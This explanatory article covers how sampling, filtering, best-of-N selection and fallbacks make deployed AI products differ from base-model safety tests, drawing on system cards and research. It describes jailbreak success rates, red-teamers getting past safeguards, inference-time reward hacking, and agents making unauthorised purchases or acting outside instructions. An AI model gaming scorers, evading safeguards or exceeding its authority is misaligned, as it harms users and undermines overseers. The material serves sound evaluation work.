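# Sampling, filtering and selection at deployment: when safety tests of the base model still apply

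## From a model's single answer to the answer a user receives

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats a language model as a probability distribution over whole answers, in which the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers call such a distribution a policy and write it π(y | x), for an answer y to a prompt x.

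The *base policy* is the model sampled once per prompt, with nothing done to the answer after generation. A product may instead draw several answers to the same prompt, discard some, rank the rest and show the user only the highest-ranked one. The *deployed pipeline* is the base policy together with every sampling, filtering, selection and fallback step between the prompt and the delivered answer. Published safety tests often examine the base policy rather than the pipeline that produces the answers users receive.

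Settings that act during generation belong to the base policy because they change the distribution from which answers are drawn, so a failure rate applies to a model at particular settings. The best known of these settings is temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable token. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly put the same safety prompts to Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google, and counted anything other than a coherent, safe answer as a failure. About 5.5% of the answers failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

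### What a typical safety test measures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, describes a typical test. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the share of prompts to which the response "did not facilitate the requested harm". The share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no further instructions. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

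OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports a "safe completion rate" for a model running without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. This is sensible because a safeguard can fail and one model may be used in several products. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards. A test of the base policy provides information about both products but doesn't fully describe either.

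Such a test estimates the average base rate across prompts. The *base rate* of a behaviour is the probability that a single draw from the base policy shows it, which varies by prompt. An average of 5% could mean that the model always fails on one prompt in twenty, or that it fails one time in twenty on every prompt. A test that draws only one answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases. According to Broadwater, safety benchmarks usually draw one to three answers per prompt, so a model that refuses once but would comply on some later draw can be mistaken for one that always refuses.

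A product that selects among a model's answers can't avoid giving the user a bad one if every answer to the prompt is bad. If one in twenty is bad, a large enough sample will nearly always contain both good and bad answers, and what the user receives depends on how the product chooses.

### One prompt on its way through a pipeline

Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe to take alongside another drug. The provider's software sends the prompt to the model 64 times and collects the answers. A safety classifier checks each answer and discards those it marks as unsafe. A second model scores the remaining answers, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If the classifier discards all 64, the user gets a standard refusal or an answer from another model.

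*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes this sequence of sampling, rejecting and ranking as typical. In the version it analyses, the system abstains if it rejects every candidate.

The classifier in the example is a *filter*, a check that accepts or discards candidates. Learned filters commonly produce a score between 0 and 1, and the provider sets a threshold below which answers are discarded. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts and responses by safety risk, is a well-known learned filter.

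The model that ranks the survivors is a *scorer*. A scorer can be a reward model, a verifier that checks a mathematical answer, a set of software tests, or another language model acting as a judge. Reward models need a little explanation. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a function r(x, y) to those choices. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

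P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. The top score in a batch therefore identifies the best of the candidates present, by the reward model's lights, and carries no promise that the best is any good. A filter with a threshold can send the whole batch away; a scorer on its own always produces a winner.

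Two selection procedures recur throughout the literature. *Best-of-N* draws N answers to one prompt and delivers the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls it a particularly popular and effective way to use extra computation when a model is answering. *Rejection sampling* draws answers until one passes a check, then delivers that answer, or stops when the budget runs out. A coding assistant that rewrites a function from scratch until the tests succeed is doing rejection sampling. Rejection sampling doesn't rank the answers that pass, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base policy. Best-of-N favours higher-scoring answers, and does so more strongly as N grows. The painkiller pipeline combines a filter with best-of-N.

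Current products also use fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an earlier model launched in June had safeguards under which a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. These safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This fallback depends on the topic of the query, whereas the one in the painkiller example depends on a failed batch of candidates. In both cases, some of what users receive comes from a model other than the one named on the product.

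Outside evaluators handled the fallback answers differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis counted them, which produced blended scores. Vals AI, another evaluator, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. These were tests of ability, but safety testers must also choose whether to measure the model or the product.

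### What the score stands for

No provider can compute how good an answer is, so a pipeline ranks answers by something it can compute. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the computable score the *proxy reward* and the quality it is meant to represent the *true reward*. For the painkiller question, the true reward would depend heavily on whether the stated dose is safe, while the proxy might depend mostly on whether the writing is clear, specific and confident. The two agree much of the time, which is why selection is useful, but they can also differ. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers that reward models score highly but people rate poorly. A filter has the same weakness, since its output is only a proxy for actual safety.

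Khalaf and colleagues compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours both good answers and answers that the scorer has overrated. In their formal treatment, selection turns the base policy into a new distribution over answers. The model's weights stay the same, but selection changes how likely users are to receive particular answers, including failures. The *delivered rate* of a behaviour is the probability that the answer the pipeline delivers shows it.

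### A small example

Suppose 1 in 100 single answers to the painkiller question recommends a dangerous dose, a base rate of 1%. The pipeline draws 64 independent answers and delivers the highest-scoring one, with no filter.

| Where the scorer ranks answers with a dangerous dose | When the user receives one | Delivered rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always below the other answers | Only if all 64 candidates contain one | Practically 0% |
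| No higher or lower than the others | As often as in a single draw | 1% |
| Always above the other answers | Whenever at least one of the 64 contains one | About 47% |

All three pipelines use the same model, so a test of single answers would give the same 1% for each. They differ in how the scorer ranks this one behaviour against the alternatives, which a test of the model alone does not measure. All three cases are plausible. A reward model trained on many comparisons about medical safety might well rank the dangerous dose last. One that mainly rewards good formatting might score it no differently from the other answers. And if the people who compared answers preferred a definite number to advice to ask a pharmacist, the dangerous answer could rank first.

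Real scorers will mostly fall between these cases, ranking the bad answer high in some wordings and low in others. With best-of-64, a base rate of 1% can produce a delivered rate anywhere from nearly zero to 47%, so selection can make a product much safer or much less safe than its model.

### Three reasons why test and use can differ

Selection is one of three reasons why a published failure rate may not match the rate in use. The other two are more familiar, and either can produce a large gap without selection.

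*Different prompts.* Developers often pick hard test cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models released in August, reports results on conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On one such set, about gore, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used representative conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. The two figures can't be compared directly because the models and categories differ, but a reader who took a score on hard cases as an estimate for average traffic would be badly misled.

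A product's system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the user's message, can also change the answer a user receives. Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 99.53% for Fable 5.1 on the consumer site claude.ai, where it runs with such instructions, compared with 94.67% without them. The failure rate fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, without any ranking or discarding of candidate answers. Someone who found a gap that large between a test and a product could easily mistakenly attribute it to a filter.

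*More prompts.* A failure rate that looks small in a test yields many failures at scale, even though the rate per answer stays the same. Broadwater multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries. At the rates measured on 90 safety and security prompts, 100,000 queries would produce about 5,361 harmful answers from Gemma 3N E4B and 1,262 from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. These are not forecasts for a real product, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer requests of this sort.

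*A different way of producing the answer.* Even when the prompt is the same and the count is irrelevant, the user's answer may not be a draw from the policy the developer tested. For example, OpenAI measured the safety of its August models at their lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use, and their capabilities at the highest. A user who chooses more effort gets a single draw from a different base policy. Sampling, filtering and selection act on finished answers, so they can change the rate of a behaviour even when the base policy is the one tested.

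Better prompts or a multiplication will deal with the first two causes. With selection, the tester doesn't know how the pipeline's filter and scorer treat the model's occasional failures. Whether a test of the base model still applies to the product depends largely on how they treat them.

### At least one of N, or the one selected

Much of the safety research on repeated sampling concerns a user who keeps trying. *Any-of-N* is the probability that at least one of N answers is harmful, while *selected-of-N* is the probability that the one answer a pipeline picks from the N is harmful. Readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

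*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) provides a clean any-of-N measurement. The experimenters gave a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no trick wording, and checked the answers by hand. For roughly 42% of the requests, at least one of the 100 answers was a harmful success. (Automated graders put the figure anywhere from 50% to 100% for the same answers, partly because some counted incoherent text as compliance.) This is a good reason to distrust a single refusal, but a product that draws 100 answers and delivers one would not necessarily do harm on 42% of these requests, because the measurement counts a request with one harmful answer the same as a request with ninety.

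Leaving aside fallback answers from another model, a provider that selects delivers one of the N candidates, so selected-of-N can never exceed any-of-N for the same draws. The two are equal when the scorer ranks harmful answers above all others, as in the 47% row of the table. A malicious user who presses "regenerate" and keeps whatever is useful acts as such a scorer.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes repeated sampling as a test of what a model can produce, as opposed to what it produces in a single instance. Neither repeated sampling nor a single sample directly measures what a pipeline delivers to the user.

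Developers report any-of-N figures too. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI allows an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. The attackers adapt to the model's answers, so the attempts are not repeated draws on one prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, plots the chance of at least one successful attack if attempts were independent, for success rates of 1%, 3% and 5% per attempt. By 64 attempts, such curves reach about 47%, 86% and 96%. The survey states that the curves are hypothetical, since near-duplicate prompts and adaptive attacks behave differently, and that results for single attempts, repeated attempts and long conversations measure different things.

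The term "best-of-N jailbreaking" adds to the confusion. It refers to an attack in which someone sends many random variations of a request until one works. Despite the name, its success is measured as any-of-N. Wachi and colleagues contrast this attack, which varies the prompt, with the setting they study, in which the prompt stays fixed and the system searches over the model's outputs.

A user may also retry with a product that already generates several answers and selects one. The chance of harm on each retry is then the delivered rate. In the painkiller example, ten independent tries with the bare model would produce at least one dangerous dose about 10% of the time. Ten tries would do so more than 99% of the time with the pipeline whose scorer favours such answers, and almost never with the pipeline whose scorer ranks them last.

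## Deciding whether tests of the base model can stand in for the product

To apply a published failure rate to a product, an evaluator needs to know how the tester produced answers and how the provider produces them for users. The two set-ups seldom match completely, so the evaluator has to judge whether the differences could change the failure rate enough to change a decision, such as whether to release the product or which safeguards to add.

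### An inventory of the pipeline

The table lists what to record. An evaluator should fill it in once for the product and once for each reported test, because developers often turn parts of the pipeline on for some tests and off for others.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model and routing | Which model and version answers, and what chooses between models |
| Instructions and settings | System prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, answer length, tools |
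| Samples | How many answers or lines of reasoning the system generates per prompt, and the limit on tokens |
| Scorer | What ranks or merges the candidates, and whether it receives the reasoning or only the final answers |
| Filters and monitors | What each one checks, its threshold, and whether it can stop an answer before the user sees it |
| Fallback | What the user gets when a safeguard triggers or every candidate fails |
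| Access | Which users and interfaces get a different configuration |

Routing is on the list because one product name can cover several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question, and smaller versions answered once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, so even an exact record of the pipeline at launch would go out of date.

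Fallbacks create a similar problem. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 rarely triggered in ordinary use, but a test made up of questions on the protected topics could trigger them on most prompts, and the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, would then answer instead. Testing Fable 5 alone on those topics would measure answers that few users of the product receive, so a tester would also need results for Opus 4.8.

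The number of samples per question can vary within a single table of results. For GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 50.6% on a set of virology questions, scored on single attempts. On a set about hands-on laboratory knowledge, it reports 79.2% under a metric labelled cons@32, which conventionally means the most common of 32 answers. The 79.2% therefore describes the model combined with voting, and is just below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of concern. The score might be lower with a single answer, or higher with a better method of choosing among the 32.

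The same model can behave very differently depending on the customer's access. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw) with this configuration, and 2.4% without it. Safeguards also vary by interface. OpenAI runs a monitor that can pause a conversation when the model seems to be acting outside its instructions, but doesn't apply it to Astra in one of its programming interfaces. In another, the monitor can raise an alert about some requests but can't pause the conversation.

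Developers also mix set-ups within one document. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without production safeguards, and its deception tests without the standard instructions used in its products. It ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place, and outside red-teamers attacked the model together with its safeguards. A reported figure such as a 98% success rate is of little use until the reader knows which set-up produced it.

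OpenAI's workplace simulations suggest that correcting for a missing part with a factor measured elsewhere is unreliable. OpenAI tested several models with and without the default instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The instructions cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Applying Sol's proportional drop to Astra would have given a predicted rate of about 1.4%.

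Finally, a tester may examine the right parts of the pipeline but in the wrong version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version the institute received prevented it from checking whether the final set-up worked. Its published result therefore describes the pipeline before the update.

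### What OpenAI tests on its Pro settings

OpenAI's Pro products are the best-documented case of a provider selling a model with extra computation around it. The GPT-5 card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking run with *parallel test-time compute*, in which the system runs several lines of reasoning on one prompt at once, then chooses or combines the results. OpenAI judged the safety results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and did not rerun those tests on it.

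OpenAI made an exception for biology and measured Pro on its biological tests. It said that parallel compute can raise scores on some tests, and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the company's "High" threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also decided to treat the model as High with or without parallel compute, so that a modest difference between the two couldn't leave Pro with weaker safeguards.

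OpenAI followed the same approach for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It again treated the base model's results as strong proxies in general, and tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". In practice, the separate results concern dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI gives these scores for three of the biological tests:

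| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's level for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A jump of 30% between models |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds its target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA that binds certain proteins | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

All the Pro scores are well below the levels for concern, so testing the base model would have led to the same decision here, but it would have given a poor estimate of Pro's ability. On biochemistry, GPT-5.5 improved on its predecessor by 1.35 points and Pro by 8.29, about six times as much. On protein binding, extra computation made no useful difference, as we would expect if the model almost never produces a right answer to choose.

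The result was closest on the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI excluded refusals, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% and Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI lists 60 questions for this test in its later Astra card. If the test was the same size in April, Pro answered 49 questions correctly, one more than the baseline. That is weak evidence that Pro is better than the experts, but OpenAI uses the baseline in its assessments, and GPT-5.5's score did not show that Pro would exceed it. The difference had no practical effect, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

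In cybersecurity, OpenAI ran Pro on CVE-Bench, where a model has to find and exploit known flaws in web applications without being told what they are. GPT-5.5 and Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI skipped Pro on a set of hacking competition problems because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. This was sensible because a problem counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so the base model's score already included the benefit of sampling repeatedly and always recognising a success.

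OpenAI's table of disallowed content (harassment, extremism, self-harm and similar categories) has no column for Pro, so readers have to rely on the proxy for these behaviours. This is harder to justify than it is for capabilities far below a threshold, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the Pro system chooses among its lines of reasoning. A selector that favours thorough answers might pick one with more harmful detail, while one trained to respect OpenAI's policies might remove most of the remaining failures.

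A test that leaves out layers that block bad answers will probably overestimate how often the product gives them. OpenAI expected this when it estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in ordinary traffic, because its estimates left out the other layers of its safety system. A layer that ranks answers by quality can raise or lower the rate, so a test that leaves it out can err in either direction.

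Evaluators have less information about GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reported at the September launch that a Pro version would be available to paid tiers. OpenAI's results for Astra on jailbreaks and unintended workplace actions have no separate column for the Pro version. Before applying these results to Astra Pro, an evaluator would need to establish that it has the same weights as Astra, and then ask what the Pro setting adds.

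### xAI's two columns

xAI did what OpenAI's critics would like for some of its tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers two modes of the same model, single-agent and multi-agent, which it abbreviates to SA and MA. Several subagents, each with its own instructions, work on the prompt in multi-agent mode. The card doesn't give their number or explain how the system combines their work, so an evaluator can't fill in two of the most important lines of the inventory. Lower numbers are better throughout:

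| Test | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful answers under jailbreaks in the user's message | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Harmful answers under jailbreaks in the system prompt | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers changed by a user's wrong suggestion | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Answers that shift with the user's stated belief | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error on expert questions | 0.19 | 0.26 |
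| Compliance with malicious tasks for agents | 0.30 | Not reported |
| Success of instructions planted in an agent's data | 0.33 | Not reported |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.27 | Not reported |

The single-agent result was an excellent proxy for the multi-agent result on direct requests. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because xAI rounded both rates to two decimal places. The multi-agent rate looks twice as high, but the underlying rates could be practically equal or differ by a factor of nearly five. Someone who cares about rare failures therefore can't tell from these figures whether the single-agent test is a good proxy under jailbreaks.

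The clearest difference is in calibration. xAI asked the model for an answer and a level of confidence, then measured how far the confidence was from the model's accuracy. The error was more than a third larger in multi-agent mode. xAI doesn't explain why, but agreement among subagents might raise the stated confidence even when they share a mistake. A provider whose users rely on the model's stated confidence in multi-agent mode could not use the single-agent figure in place of a multi-agent test.

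xAI left out multi-agent results for dishonesty because the test replaces the system prompt, and doing so would interfere with the subagents' instructions. Standard tests often assume that the tester can control everything the model receives. As pipelines become more complicated, more of these tests will stop working on them, and results for the base model may be the only ones available.

xAI also ran all its tests of dangerous capabilities in single-agent mode. On questions about failed laboratory procedures, the model matched the human baseline of 79%, so even a small gain from extra agents would have put it ahead. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 doesn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it didn't exceed the best existing models on a hacking benchmark. That conclusion, too, rests on a single-agent score. OpenAI tested its parallel setting mainly for what it could do, while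 xAI tested its own mainly for how it behaved. A full assessment would need both.

### The dispute over Pro models

Critics have objected to OpenAI's practice at least since o3-pro, the Pro version of its o3 model. OpenAI published no separate card for o3-pro and referred readers to the o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same. Some critics replied that the document is called a system card because the model isn't the only thing that matters. They argued that if OpenAI had skipped an assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. Others accepted that the weights were the same but still wanted o3-pro's scores, which would presumably differ.

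The argument resumed in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only Thinking. Two outside researchers complained that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and had been released without any published safety results. A little earlier, while testing models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, they had accidentally run GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and found that it scored noticeably higher.

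The researchers later corrected their account, noting that others had already raised the issue for o3-pro and GPT-5, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with software around it that used extra computation, rather than a separate model. They also acknowledged the explanation in the GPT-5 card. They stood by their main recommendation that a small independent team should quickly test such products after release. They added that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 Pro on biology for a reason that might apply equally to GPT-5.4 Pro, and that outsiders could not check whether it had tested that model as well.

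The LAB-Bench observation is modest evidence. It came from an accidental run, and it concerned ability, so it doesn't show whether Pro refuses harmful requests less often. It is consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5, where Pro gained clearly on some biological tests. The correction matters more for the dispute. Once both sides accept that Pro has the same weights as the base model, they disagree about how far that allows tests of the base model to stand in for tests of Pro.

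### Are the same weights enough?

A commenter in that discussion offered the best case for using proxies. On the commenter's reading, OpenAI believes its checks should establish that a model is safe to release even if someone puts malicious *scaffolding* (software that runs a model repeatedly and handles its outputs) around it. If the model is safe under any scaffolding, it must be safe under OpenAI's own. OpenAI's only stated reason in the GPT-5 card is that Pro is the same model in a different setting.

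The argument is strong for misuse. Anyone with access to the base model can sample many answers and have a model pick the best, so a determined attacker would lose little if OpenAI withheld Pro. The attacker's imitation of Pro would be imperfect, because OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning. If the base model is dangerous with a simple scaffold, the developer has a problem whether or not it sells a Pro version.

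The argument also holds for claims about what a model can ever output. Let H be the set of harmful answers to a prompt x. If the base policy never produces an answer in H, so that π(H | x) = 0, then no candidate is in H, and a pipeline that delivers one of the candidates can't deliver a harmful answer. This holds for any number of samples and any scorer.

Two conditions limit its use. First, the rate must be exactly zero, which no finite test can show, and a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any sequence of tokens. Second, the pipeline must deliver one of the candidates unchanged. If it instead puts ten candidates into a new prompt and asks the model to combine them, the user receives the base model's answer to a prompt that no tester used. Ten answers that are each too vague to be dangerous might together contain enough detail to be a problem.

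The argument fails for claims about rates. In the painkiller example, the delivered rate varied widely with the scorer, although the weights were the same in every case. An evaluator can calculate the most a rate can rise from the number of samples, but can't tell whether it will rise or fall just from knowing that two products share their weights.

Tests of the base model also can't stand in for the product when measuring capability at a fixed budget. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests on expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, with wide margins of error on both. The security company Irregular found a larger gap on long attack scenarios, where GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 at least once but had an average success rate of 26%. A product with several attempts built in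 can do more per request than single-attempt tests suggest.

How much repeated attempts help depends on the tasks. If every expert task had the same two-in-three chance of success, five independent attempts would solve 99.6% of them. The institute measured 90.5%, which suggests that some tasks were much harder for the model than others, and that repetition helped less on those. The gain also depends on the scorer. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works by running it, so they can easily pick out a successful attempt. A person with ten proposed laboratory procedures may need weeks to find out which is best, and a Pro system that ranks them has to rely on a model's judgement.

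OpenAI's own warnings also undercut the commenter's premise. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards state that its capability tests give a lower bound, and that other scaffolding could bring out behaviour it didn't observe. A lower bound can't show that a model is safe under any scaffolding. With sustained effort, OpenAI's expert red-teamers also got past GPT-5.5's own refusals and obtained assistance with biological misuse. A separate classifier identified the serious cases, and the final safeguards blocked them. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.5 therefore relied on the model together with its filters. To extend that case to Pro, one would want evidence that the filters work as well on the answers Pro selects.

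Tests of the base model can stand in for tests of the product if the developer runs them with scaffolding at least as powerful as the product's. OpenAI came close to this in its cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5. To rule out the most dangerous level of capability, it used large amounts of computation, ran parallel lines of investigation over several days, and checked with separate programs whether an attack had worked. The model found promising flaws but produced no complete exploit of the most serious kind. If a Pro system has a smaller budget and no better way to recognise success, that result is good evidence that Pro would fail too.

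The same method can reveal danger. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allowed up to 64 subagents and gave the system only a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. The system built a working attack on a browser after 29 hours and adapted it to the official release after 12 more. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level. An evaluator who had seen only single short attempts would have had much less reason to give it that rating.

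An outside evaluator with no access to a provider's scaffolding can make a rough check. The commenter suggested drawing several answers from the base model, asking a model to choose the best, and comparing the failure rate with that of single answers. If the rate barely changes across a few plausible ways of choosing, tests of the base model become a more credible proxy for the product. If it changes a lot, the evaluator needs the provider's real scorer.

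### What the rules require

Two sets of rules bear on the question, and neither requires a developer to repeat every safety test in every setting it sells.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter commit to evaluating a model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. They also commit to drawing out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the code lists test-time compute among the things to vary. On a natural reading, a company that plans to sell a parallel setting should test a comparable set-up. But this duty concerns large-scale risks such as weapons and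 cyberattacks, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals mainly with disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe how many samples to draw or what scaffolding to use. It also lets the developer explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A Pro setting that leaves the weights unchanged may not qualify under a developer's criteria. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers some reason to be careful about presenting base model results as results for the product.

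## Calculating how far selection can change the rate of a behaviour

An evaluator who knows a behaviour's base rate and the number of candidates can calculate the highest and lowest delivered rates that best-of-N could produce, without knowing anything about the scorer. The 47% in the painkiller example came from such a calculation. These limits are informative when failures are rare and N is small, but almost useless for systems that select many times during one task.

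Sixty-four candidates is a realistic number. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that the best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

### How selection changes the probability of one answer

Take a single prompt and suppose that no two different answers receive the same score. Let F(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than y. For y to win, one candidate must be y and the other N − 1 must all score lower. A given candidate is y with probability π(y), the others all score lower with probability F(y)^(N−1), and any of the N candidates could be the winner. Best-of-N therefore delivers y with probability

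π_N(y) ≈ N × π(y) × F(y)^(N−1).

The formula is approximate because it ignores batches in which y turns up more than once, which rarely happens with long answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact version. The winner is y when all N candidates score no higher than y but don't all score lower, so

π_N(y) = (F(y) + π(y))^N − F(y)^N.

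*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this difference as π(y) times a sum of N terms. Each term is a product of probabilities and can't exceed 1, so no answer can become more than N times as likely as under the base policy.

Only an answer's rank matters here, not the size of its score. With N = 64, selection has these effects:

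| Where the answer ranks among base answers | Probability of delivery relative to a single draw |
|---|---|
| At the very top | 64 times |
| 99th percentile | 34 times |
| 95th percentile | 2.5 times |
| 90th percentile | About one twelfth |
| Median | Practically zero |

Best-of-64 makes answers above roughly the 93.6th percentile more likely and all others less likely. A product that uses it therefore draws nearly all its answers from a small part of the distribution that the base test sampled. A test of 1,000 single answers would contain only about 64 from that part.

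The N-fold limit also has a simpler proof, which works even when scores tie. A pipeline can deliver y only if y is among the N candidates, and the probability of that is at most the expected number of copies of y, which is N × π(y). The candidates don't have to be independent, as long as each one, taken by itself, is a draw from the base policy.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same limit to the scorer's mistakes. They measure how often a scorer picks the wrong winner when it compares two base answers. This error rate can be up to N times as high when one of the two answers was selected by best-of-N. A scorer that gets 0.5% of ordinary comparisons wrong could get as many as 32% wrong with best-of-64. A reward model's high accuracy on answers sampled singly therefore needs the same caution as a base policy's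 low failure rate.

### From a base rate to a range of delivered rates

Suppose the base policy fails on a prompt with probability p. Whatever the scorer does, the pipeline must deliver a failure if all N candidates are failures, and can't deliver one if none are. With independent candidates, the delivered rate must therefore lie between

p^N and 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The rate reaches the lower limit if the scorer ranks every failure below every acceptable answer, and the upper limit if it does the reverse. It stays at p if the scores are unrelated to whether an answer fails. For p = 1% and N = 64, the lower limit is 10^−128 and the upper limit is 47.4%, compared with 64% for the cruder upper limit N × p. The two upper limits are nearly equal when N × p is small, so multiplying the base rate by N is a good shortcut in that case.

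Most scorers will produce a rate within this wide range. Suppose the dangerous painkiller answers, still 1% of the total, are spread evenly through the top tenth of scores, so that they make up a tenth of that group. The highest-scoring answer in a batch of 64 almost always comes from the top tenth, so the delivered rate is about 10%. If the same answers were spread evenly through the other nine tenths, the delivered rate would be about 0.001%. A modest preference for confident wording in the scorer could be enough to produce one case rather than the other.

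A published failure rate is usually an average over prompts, and the upper limit still holds for averages. Selection can raise the rate less when failures are concentrated on a few prompts. If the model always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, the delivered rate is 1% for any scorer and any N. If it fails 1% of the time on every prompt, the rate can reach 47%. A test with one answer per prompt can't rule out the second case, so an evaluator has to allow for it.

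The calculation assumes that the pipeline draws candidates from the policy the tester examined, on similar prompts, and delivers one of them unchanged. If a filter can reject a whole batch, the upper limit still applies to failures as a share of all prompts, but failures as a share of answered prompts can exceed it. For example, if the filter rejects every candidate on half the prompts, that share can be up to twice the limit.

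Khalaf and colleagues analyse a softer version of best-of-N that picks among the N candidates at random, with odds that rise with the score. A setting controls how steeply the odds rise. At zero, all candidates are equally likely and the delivered rate is p, while a very high setting reproduces ordinary best-of-N. The upper limit applies at every setting. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of candidates for each prompt, which can multiply an answer's probability by at most the average number of candidates.

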